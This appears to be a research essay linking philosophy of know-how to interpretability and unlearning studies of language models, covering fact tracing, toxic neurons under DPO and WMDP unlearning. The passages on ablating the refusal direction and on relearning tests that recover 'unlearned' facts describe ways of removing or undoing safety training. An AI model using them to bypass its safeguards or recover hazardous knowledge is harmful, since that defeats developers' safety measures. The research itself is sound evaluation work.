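In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that language models can have one of knowing-that and knowing-how without the other. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 worked on two kinds of task. In one, it tried to make computer programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into something a machine can run. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier. In each round, the model read measurements, stated a diagnosis, chose a change and saw the result.

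| Task | Actions that helped | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one case the model made a program about 1% faster and attributed the gain to fewer failed memory look-ups, though their number had hardly changed. In another it correctly saw that a new training method had made learning unstable, but its fix increased the classifier's error. Chacón Sartori describes the pattern in the first task as knowing-how without knowing-that, and in the second as the reverse.

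An intellectualist can accept all of this. "Knowing-that" here means knowing *why* an action works, whereas Stanley and Williamson require only knowing *that* it is a way to get the result. A cook may know that resting dough makes it easier to roll and be completely wrong about why. Similarly, knowing what has gone wrong in training is different from knowing a way to fix it, and a model that can't fix it may lack the second piece of knowledge. Chacón Sartori says the finding does not resolve the debate about Ryle.

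The figures are also somewhat uncertain. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 points. In a side experiment that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, average success at speeding up programs peaked at 33%, far below 72%.

### What each position leads one to expect

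Nobody devised the three positions with neural networks in mind, so it takes some interpretation to derive expectations about unlearning from them. For Ryle and for Stanley and Williamson, the relevant comparison is between a skill and the facts about it. For the view that toxicity is a tendency, the relevant comparison is between the tendency to insult people and knowledge about insults.

| | Ryle | Stanley and Williamson | Toxicity as a tendency |
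|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | **No prediction** | **No prediction** | **No prediction** about place, though it should be possible to change how often a model insults people without changing what it knows |
| **Return after training** | Practice restores a lost skill and statements alone do not; **no prediction** about speed | The same, if the model needs the facts in a practical form; **no prediction** about speed | The tendency can return without new facts; **no prediction** about speed |
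| **Filtering** | Leaving out statements about a task does not prevent the skill if examples of the task remain | The same, if the model can learn the practical form from examples | Leaving out facts about insults does not prevent the tendency; **no prediction** about leaving out the insults themselves |
| **Spread** | A real loss shows in doing the task, correcting others and teaching it; **no prediction** about other skills | A real loss shows wherever the model would have used the facts | Insults become rarer in all the conditions where the tendency showed, while quiz scores stay the same |

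Neither side in the debate about know-how predicts where knowledge is stored. Ryle thought that when we attribute a disposition to someone, we are not reporting a hidden state, and an intellectualist can accept that a brain or network stores one kind of knowledge in many places. Someone who accepts the argument from HM would expect facts and skills to be stored in different places, but that expectation comes from the argument's second and third premises.

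Ryle and his opponents also agree on most of the rest. If a model lost a skill but could still state the facts about it, an intellectualist could answer that the model had lost the practical form of those facts. This answer would be testable only if the intellectualist had said beforehand what in the model counts as that form. Pavese's comparison with computer programs is a start, since it suggests looking for the simple operations that a system combines to perform a task. Even then, the two sides could disagree about whether a model that has those operations thereby knows a fact.

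### Which comparison tests which claim

Comparing toxicity with facts does not test Ryle's view of skill against Stanley and Williamson's. If researchers found toxicity and facts in different layers, and toxicity always returned faster after unlearning, both sides could accept the result. Stanley and Williamson never claimed that an inclination to insult people is knowledge, and the result would not support Ryle's view because toxicity isn't a skill.

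To test those two views, a researcher needs a skill and a set of facts about the same subject. The researcher could take two copies of a model that knows a programming language, and train one to unlearn facts about the language and the other to unlearn how to write it. The researcher would then give both copies a quiz about the language and a set of programming tasks. To test whether toxicity is a tendency, the researcher would compare how often a model insults people unasked with how well it writes insults on request and what it knows about insults.

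### When a difference of degree looks like a difference in kind

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a patient does much better on one task than on another, and a double dissociation when a second patient shows the opposite pattern. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular and invented words but only 47% of irregular ones, while another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even simple invented ones. Many psychologists would infer that reading uses two separate parts of the mind, one for rules and one for whole words.

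A single dissociation is weak evidence of a difference in kind, since one task may be harder than the other. Two opposite dissociations can also mislead. Suppose light unlearning leaves a model with 80% on the quiz and 60% on the programming tasks, and heavier unlearning leaves a second copy with 20% and 40%. The first copy does better on the quiz than on the tasks, and the second does the reverse. But the first copy scores higher than the second on both, so the amount of damage could explain the whole pattern if the quiz score falls faster than the task score as damage increases.

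The pattern is more informative if each copy beats the other on one test. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) includes a short proof of why. Let $C$ be the quiz score and $D$ the task score, and suppose that both depend on one quantity $p$, such as how much of the network is intact:

$$C = f(p), \qquad D = g(p), \qquad \text{where neither } f \text{ nor } g \text{ falls as } p \text{ rises.}$$

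If copy 1 has the lower quiz score, then $p_1 < p_2$. If it also has the higher task score, then $p_1 > p_2$. Both can't be true, so no single quantity of this sort explains the scores.

A double dissociation doesn't establish two separate mechanisms. Bullinaria reports that general damage to one undivided network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. This happens because networks learn frequent items and items that fit a pattern sooner, and it takes more damage to lose them. For example, extra training on "dint" improves a network's reading of "tint", because both words need similar weight changes, while training on "pint" makes it worse. Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering separate parts of the mind, though even a single dissociation can rule out theories that can't reproduce it.

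The same problem affects comparisons between toxicity and facts. Web text contains abuse on many subjects, and many of these examples reinforce each other. The fact that an invented author's father was a florist appears in only a handful of sentences, and learning about other authors' fathers doesn't help a model predict it. The model could therefore lose the fact much sooner than the toxicity even if it stored both in the same way.

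Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying breadth and kind independently. They would need a narrow fact, such as the florist's trade; a broad fact, such as that Biden was president; a narrow tendency, such as insulting only users who mention trains; and a broad tendency, such as general rudeness. They could teach a model the narrow tendency with as few examples as the florist fact. If the narrow tendency behaves like the narrow fact under unlearning, breadth probably explains the difference. If the two tendencies resemble each other and differ from both facts, that is evidence of a difference in kind.

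## Where facts and behaviours are found inside the model

Researchers have mostly looked for facts, skills and toxicity in separate studies, using different tools. They usually look for the layer and token at which the model uses a fact, whereas for toxicity they usually look for a direction in the activations, meaning a line along which toxicity varies. If these studies find that facts have a location and toxicity has a direction, the difference is partly due to the tools.

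### Tracing a fact to a place

The main tool for facts is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They gave a model the start of a sentence about, say, the Eiffel Tower, and added random noise to the tower's name until the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. They then ran the model again with the noise, but restored the original activation at one layer and one token. If this brought back the right answer, that activation carried the fact. Their experiments pointed to the middle layers, and within those to the feed-forward part. (Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.)

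Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a variant that needs no noise:

1. Give the model a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and have it answer TRUE or FALSE. Record the activation at every layer and token.
2. Do the same with a false statement that differs only in its subject, "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activation with the one from the true statement.
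4. Record $\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$, and repeat for every layer and token.

Suppose the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.1 and FALSE 0.9 for the Seattle statement, so the logarithm of their ratio is about −2.2. If replacing one activation changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the logarithm rises to about 1.4, which shows that the activation matters a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacements that mattered were at the city, the country and the last token of the prompt. Atil and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that the city matters most in earlier layers, the country in early to middle layers, and the last token in middle to late layers.

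In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues showed that tracing a fact to a layer does not help in choosing the best layer to edit. They could replace a fact by editing weights in a different place from the one tracing had picked out. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact. In one variant, tracing was somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

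The two findings are compatible. Tracing shows where information passes during one run of the model, but an edit anywhere along that route can change the answer, so the place tracing identifies isn't necessarily the best place to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has removed a fact. If a developer can change an answer by editing one layer while another layer carries the fact, whatever originally produced the answer may still be there.

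### Dangerous knowledge in a fifth of the parts

Das and Roy (2026) later used a more demanding form of tracing in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. They matched dangerous questions from the WMDP benchmark with harmless questions on the same topics, then copied activations between them in both directions. If copying a part's harmless activation into the dangerous question lowers the score of the right answer, the model needs that part to answer. If copying its dangerous activation into the harmless question raises that score, the part helps produce the answer. Das and Roy ranked the parts of each model by the sum of the two effects.

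The top 20% of parts accounted for about 58% of the effect in Qwen3-8B, 51% in Gemma-3-4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini, compared with the 20% expected if the effect were spread evenly. The knowledge was therefore concentrated in these parts, though the others still contributed. When Das and Roy edited 1% of Qwen's parameters, chosen by this ranking, the average WMDP score fell from 62.1% to 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Editing 5% lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points and reduced general performance to 91.8%.

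This shows that editing a small set of weights can be enough to lower the score substantially, though 41% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Editing other weights might also work. Das and Roy cite a 2025 study which found that the parameters attributed to a piece of knowledge are not necessarily the ones a developer must change to make a model forget it. The matched questions Das and Roy used also differ in whether the intent is harmful, so some of what they traced may be the model's recognition of a dangerous request rather than its knowledge of the answer.

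### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

To look for toxicity, researchers often start from individual neurons. The feed-forward part of a layer consists of thousands of them, and each neuron $i$ has two lists of weights, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. For an incoming activation $x$, the output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into something close to zero. The key therefore determines when the neuron fires, and the value vector determines what it adds to the activation when it does. Adding a value vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less.

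Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxicity in the value vectors of GPT2-medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations to separate toxic from harmless comments, using a dataset of more than 560,000 comments. The probe was right 94% of the time, and its weights define a direction for toxicity. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction and checked which tokens each one made more likely. Several raised the probability of swear words, one of words like "delusional" and "arrogant", and another of "disgrace" and "coward".

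A vector that promotes rude words may not cause the model to write rude text, so Lee and colleagues tested this by changing GPT-2's activations. The model's average toxicity score was 0.453 on 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extremely toxic text. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

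They then applied DPO, a form of preference training. They generated 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, and training on about 6,000 of them was enough to reduce toxicity to 0.208. But the toxic value vectors and the rest of the model had hardly changed. The weights in every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values, where 1 means the same direction.

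The toxic neurons fired less often because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the activations, which no longer matched the toxic keys. In a toy example, a toxic neuron with key $(1, -1)$ fires on an incoming activation of $(2, 1)$ because their dot product is $2 - 1 = 1$. If earlier layers shift the activation to $(1.2, 1.4)$, the product becomes $-0.2$ and the neuron adds almost nothing, although its key and value vectors are unchanged. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic regions, and it helps explain why toxicity is easy to bring back.

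By the definition used for facts, DPO only suppressed toxicity, because the vectors that produced the toxic text are still in the model. The result looks better if toxicity is a tendency. The toxic value vectors hold something like a stock of abusive words, which a polite speaker can also have. DPO changed when the model drew on that stock, much as a change in a tendency would. If toxicity is a tendency, we would also expect DPO to have left the model's knowledge of insults intact. Lee and colleagues measured general language quality but did not quiz the model about insults, so we can't tell from their study whether it did.

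The bypass may also be due more to DPO than to toxicity. DPO discourages large departures from the original model, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why the training made small changes everywhere. They contrast it with other fine-tuning that made larger changes in a few late layers. If they are right, using DPO to stop a model from stating a fact might also leave the fact in the model.

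### How much the toxic neurons explain

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of GPT-2 and three larger models, found that reduced activity in toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect. The researchers took each model before DPO and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. If those neurons explained the effect, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO does.

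| Model | Toxicity before | With the 256 toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. In each model, between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction after DPO, and the others moved them towards it. Toxicity fell because the first group slightly outweighed the second. Many neurons in the first group had value vectors pointing away from toxicity, and DPO made them more active.

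Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative. Setting all four groups to their activity after DPO reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. Together the four groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction, about half of the model's neurons, which makes this result less surprising.

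A second experiment is more convincing because it uses no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed the activity of 55% of neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of their value vectors. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama, and more than DPO did in the other three models, without changing any weights, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences became somewhat less accurate. Toxicity in these models seems to depend on a great many neurons that each contribute very little.

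For their measurements, they assumed that toxicity is a single direction, which they took from the last layer. When they allowed three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pushed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, so the four groups no longer made sense.

### An edit aimed at the toxic region

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to change the region itself instead of bypassing it. Their method, DINM, needs only one harmful request, paired with a safe and an unsafe response. It finds the layer where the activations for the two responses differ most, then trains only that layer's value vectors to make the safe response more likely, with a penalty for changing the answer to an unrelated question.

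DINM raised Mistral-7B's share of safe responses to new harmful requests from 47% to 97%. Wang and colleagues then used a toxicity probe to compare DINM with DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. DPO and fine-tuning barely changed the toxicity measured in the toxic region, but they shifted the activations flowing into it. DINM left those activations unchanged and reduced the region's toxicity by 2.72%. Wang and colleagues conclude that DINM partly erases the toxic region, though they call this mechanism hypothetical.

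There are good reasons to doubt it. DINM freezes everything before the edited weights, so the edit cannot change what flows into them for a given text. The finding of no shift therefore follows from the method's design. A reduction of 2.72% also seems too small to explain such a large gain in safety, so the probe probably misses most of what the edit did. The edited model sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, which suggests that DINM mainly taught it to refuse. In this study, "toxic" means giving unsafe answers to requests like where to sell stolen art, which has little to do with insulting people.

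The study gives some evidence that location matters. When Wang and colleagues edited a random layer instead of the one they had located, the average success rate fell from 97% to 68% on Mistral, and from 89% to 80% on a Llama model. Hase and colleagues had also found that the choice of layer affects fact editing, but that causal tracing failed to identify the right layer. Wang and colleagues found at least a fairly good one with a cruder comparison of activations.

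### What post-training leaves in place

Du and colleagues traced facts in Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The two maps of important layers and tokens were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 on seven sets of statements. One set came from the post-training data, so the result also covers facts that post-training had touched. Copying activations from the original model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new ways of representing the same facts.

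They also looked at two directions. For truthfulness, they averaged the activations for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

$$\mathbf{t} = \text{mean}(h_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{false}})$$

The direction barely changed in post-training. A classifier based on the original model's direction classified statements about cities from the post-trained model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, slightly better than one based on the post-trained model's own direction.

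For refusal, they did the same with harmful and harmless requests, and this direction did change. To test it, they removed it from the model's activations. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction scaled to length one, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

so that $(3, 4)$, with $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (1, 0)$, becomes $(0, 4)$. The finished Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. With its own refusal direction removed it refused 1%, but removing the original model's direction left the figure at 95%. The original model's direction did have a large effect on an intermediate model that had gone through only part of post-training. Adding it made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

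Atil and colleagues cite these results, along with those on toxic vectors, as evidence that models represent knowledge and toxicity differently. The comparison is not quite fair, because post-training aims to make models refuse harmful requests and mostly does not aim to change facts, so we would expect it to change refusal more than facts. Du and colleagues also did not test toxicity, and refusing a harmful request is a different tendency from insulting people.

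The results can also be read as showing that toxicity has two parts, a stock of abusive language, which behaves like knowledge, and whatever makes the model use it, which behaves like refusal. Facts stayed in the same places through post-training, as toxic value vectors did through DPO. In both cases, training preserved what the model had learned in pretraining but changed the conditions under which the model used it. This reading is only a suggestion, because the evidence comes from different models and measurements, but it fits the view that a tendency to insult people is separate from knowing how to insult them.

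### Blocking a skill

Most of the work on skills is about whether a developer can disable one and keep the others. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to make language models unlearn school mathematics, Python programming and reading in seven languages.

Their first method, Neuron Adjust, compares how active each neuron is during two tasks, such as mathematics and programming. If a neuron's activity looks more typical of the skill to be forgotten, the method shifts it towards the level typical of the other skill. The second method, Key Space Detection, treats the activity of all the neurons in a layer as a point and draws a box around the points for questions that use the skill to be forgotten, such as mathematics. If a new question falls inside the box, the method blocks the answer and prints a message that the query isn't valid.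 In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box reaching 15 to 20 standard deviations from the centre held nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones.

Key Space Detection cut performance on the chosen skill by more than 80% in most tests, with losses of less than 10% elsewhere. But neither method changes any weights, and Key Space Detection is essentially a filter inside the model. Like the packing around the glass in the earlier comparison, it keeps the skill from showing without removing it. The results show that the model represents mathematics questions differently from programming questions, which it could do even if it were bad at both. The same method could presumably also detect questions about a single author.

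The failures are more informative about where skills are. An older method, Selective Pruning, deletes the neurons that matter most for one skill relative to another. It removed mathematics and kept programming, but when it was used to remove programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. Li, Sun and Weng suspect that the two skills share neurons. In one case they examined, neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers. Languages overlapped too, since using Neuron Adjust to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language.

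We would expect this from Pavese's keyboard analogy, in which disabling a key ruins every tune that uses it. It doesn't favour either Ryle or the intellectualists, because both can accept that skills share parts. Li, Sun and Weng measured general knowledge alongside each skill, but they did not test whether a model that could no longer program still knew facts about programming.

### Recitation, arithmetic and reasoning

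*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tests how the same edit affects a model's facts and skills. The researchers sorted the model's weights by how widely the model uses them, without specifying in advance what any of the weights were for.

The sorting relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 texts. One direction in the weights matters only for a single memorized text, with a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the rest. Another matters a little for every text, with a curvature of 2 each time. Averaged over all the texts, the first direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the second has a curvature of 2. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove what the model rarely uses while keeping what it uses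 all the time.

For each weight matrix $W$, Merullo and colleagues collected the incoming activations and the gradients on the outgoing side over about 20 million tokens. From these they calculated directions $v_j$ for the input and $u_i$ for the output, each with a number, $\mu_j$ or $\lambda_i$, for its strength. The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top W v_j)\; u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

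In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, they kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They then compared the edited model's scores with those of the original.

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
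| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The second and third rows compare questions asked with and without the source text. Both kinds test whether the model can find and use a fact, while questions without the text also test whether the model has stored it. The edit hardly affected the model's ability to find and use facts, but clearly damaged its stored knowledge. Similarly, the amnesic patient HM could still do the star-tracing task if someone explained it to him each day.

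The results in the table don't split along the line between skills and facts, however. Performance fell more on mathematics than on factual recall, and hardly fell on logical reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that exact calculation may need directions the model uses for little else. If it memorized the sums, part of its skill at arithmetic is remembering facts such as 7 + 5 = 12, which fits the intellectualist view. But logical reasoning survived the edit, which shows that other skills don't work that way, or at least don't depend on the same weights.

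The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model's knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while its accuracy in naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The effect follows frequency only roughly, but it supports the suspicion that how widely the model uses a fact or skill explains much of the apparent difference between facts and behaviours. A widely used fact survived the edit much as reasoning did, while a narrow skill suffered along with rarely used facts. Merullo and colleagues did not test toxicity, but if breadth determines what survives, this edit should remove a habit of insulting only users who mention trains and leave general rudeness in place.

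Choosing which layers to edit required examples of memorized text, so the method relied on some information about its target. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

### One loss for knowledge and another for toxicity

Atil and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they tried both targets in the same four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For dangerous knowledge, they modified RMU to use only the direction of the activations, not their length, and to adjust the balance between forgetting and retaining during training.

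This loss achieved only the 2 to 3% reduction in toxicity mentioned earlier, so they looked at how the models represent toxicity. They trained a separate probe at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the directions the probes found. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means an angle of more than 60 degrees. The directions were more alike only in the late layers. Each direction also drew on many of the numbers in an activation, and none dominated.

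A loss that blocks toxicity along one layer's direction may therefore miss it at another layer. Their toxicity loss uses a set $I$ of nine layers, three early, three middle and three late, and penalizes whatever lies along each layer's own toxic direction $\mathbf{d}^i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i \in I} \left(M^i_{\text{updated}}(x) \cdot \mathbf{d}^i\right)^2\right]$$

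Here $M^i_{\text{updated}}(x)$ is the activation at layer $i$ for the last token of a toxic text $x$. The loss is zero when the activation is at right angles to the toxic direction in all nine layers. This loss achieved the larger reduction, of 6 to 24%.

Atil and colleagues score both tasks by multiplying a forgetting score by a retention score, and higher is better. Retention is the MMLU score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. For example, a model with a toxicity of 0.3 and an MMLU score of 62.5% gets $(1 - 0.3) \times 0.5 = 0.35$. A model scores well above zero even before any unlearning.

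| Model | Knowledge: untouched | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new loss | Toxicity: untouched | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The new toxicity loss has the best toxicity score on every model, but the improvement is clear only on Llama. The new knowledge loss has the best score on three models but scores 0.00 on Llama. Given how the score works, this almost certainly means that the method damaged Llama so badly that its MMLU result fell to the level of guessing.

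The table also weakens the argument that toxicity needs its own kind of loss. Ordinary RMU did badly on toxicity, but on this measure it did almost as badly on knowledge, where it improved on the untouched model by more than 0.01 only for Mistral. Because RMU failed on both targets in three of the four models, its results are little help in showing how the targets differ.

Atil and colleagues tried the knowledge loss on toxicity, but they report no results for the toxicity loss on knowledge. The knowledge loss pushes activations towards a random target, while the toxicity loss removes a direction learned from examples and acts at many more layers. Any of these differences could explain why the toxicity loss worked better on toxicity, and might make it better on knowledge too.

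Their own tests on Llama suggest that the number of layers matters a great deal. Applying the toxicity loss to only one or two layers usually left toxicity near its original level, while applying it to three or more reduced toxicity further on average. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number. So the toxicity loss, like RMU, tends to fail when it acts on few layers.

Removing learned directions has worked on knowledge as well. Das and Roy's method finds the directions that distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones, drops whatever they share with general abilities, and removes the rest from the chosen weights. Removing one direction left the WMDP score at about 52%, and removing eight lowered it to 41%, so the knowledge, like toxicity, was not contained in a single direction.

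In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) treat everything a model knows about one person or thing as a direction. They average the activations for many prompts about the subject and subtract an average for random noise. They then remove the resulting direction with the formula that Du and colleagues used for refusal, and train the model to behave the same way without the intervention. This achieved "true erasure" in four of nine models by their own criterion, which requires that the model neither name the subject nor give the name much early probability. The direction may capture the model's recognition of a name more than the facts attached to it. Still, their work shows that the tools used on toxicity can also be used on facts.

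Swanand Kadhe and colleagues had already treated the two targets as one problem in 2024. Their procedure divides the forget set by attributes of the texts, unlearns each part separately and merges the resulting models. Atil and colleagues cite it as an example of the approach they reject. But a developer could follow this procedure and still use one loss on the texts about weapons and another on the abusive texts. Testing whether the targets themselves need different losses would require applying both losses to both targets, at the same layers of the same models.

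## Whether removed facts and behaviours return with further training

After unlearning, a model can score low on a test of a fact or behaviour it still retains, so researchers train it a little further and check whether the fact or behaviour returns. They can learn little from the result unless they know what the further training could have taught the model on its own.

### Practising some facts and testing others

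Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this problem for facts. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and imagine a second model whose training texts all said 1949. If unlearning removes the answer, nobody should be able to tell from the weights afterwards which date the model had read. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, this means

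$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of various events in the twentieth century.
2. Split them at random into a practice set $T$ and a test set $V$.
3. Make the model unlearn both sets.
4. Train the unlearned model to answer the questions in $T$ correctly.
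5. Ask it the questions in $V$.

Knowing when the Titanic sank doesn't help anyone work out when the World Health Organization began. So if the model can answer the questions in $V$ after being trained on $T$, it must have had those answers already. The training only increased what Deeb and Roger call the model's "propensity to output the unlearned facts". Their test for a fact therefore works by reversing the model's tendency to withhold the answers.

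They ran the test on Llama-3-8B after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or training on random wrong answers. The unlearning texts were ordinary sentences, while the practice and test questions were multiple choice, since a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. There were 628 practice questions and 157 test questions. The main result is a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after practice}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after practice}}$$

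For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. In one series of tests, stronger unlearning with RMU reduced accuracy on other material to 25%, but further training still restored much of the supposedly forgotten information.

The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 62%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model has regained about 37 of the 45 points above chance, or 81%.

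Deeb and Roger ran two further experiments to check that the test measures what it should. They invented random birthdays for random names and gave the practice questions to a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its best score on the test questions was 31.2%, barely above guessing, so practice taught it almost nothing about the other birthdays. They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and practice raised it to 83%.

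A low score after further training on some of the facts would be weaker evidence than a high one. If a separate mechanism suppressed each fact, training the model on some facts might not restore its access to the others, and the test would wrongly suggest that they had been removed.

Many relearning tests lack this kind of control. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that some tests give the model so much new information that they reteach the forgotten material. They also find that results vary widely from task to task, so published evaluations may overstate or understate the success of unlearning. Multiple-choice scores may overstate how much usable knowledge returns. According to the LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40–47% of the recovered answers on WMDP looked genuine on closer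 reading, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. Still, a model needs information to pick the right letter far more often than chance, so facts do seem to survive unlearning.

### Sentence form and topic

Forgotten material can also return after training on harmless text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences matters more than whether the harmless text shares a topic with the forgotten material, which was the usual explanation.

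They used TOFU's invented authors and made a model unlearn ten of them. The test was whether the model could again give an author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They compared two sets of texts for the further training. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form of words as the test. To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

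$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

For instance, "cat" and "cart" differ by one change and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

Training on the similar sentences brought back more names under all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, many further training steps on questions about the same authors restored no names, even though those questions contained the names the model had to produce. A few steps on other authors' names did restore them. Gradient ascent had probably taught the model mainly not to complete sentences of the form "The author's full name is", and training on such sentences undid this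 even when they were about other authors.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, the benchmark that had supported the explanation by topic. Its sets of texts differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When they trained every model for the same number of steps and compared their best scores, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, training on mock-Latin filler text restored about as much as training on passages about Harry Potter.

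When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, the model forgot faster and much less came back. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts in different wordings. Facts were easier to remove when the model had learned them in several wordings, but harder to remove when it had learned them from a passage that also contained facts to be kept. Facts on the web usually appear in many wordings and alongside other facts, so pretrained knowledge should be subject to both effects, one making removal easier and the other making it harder.

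### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

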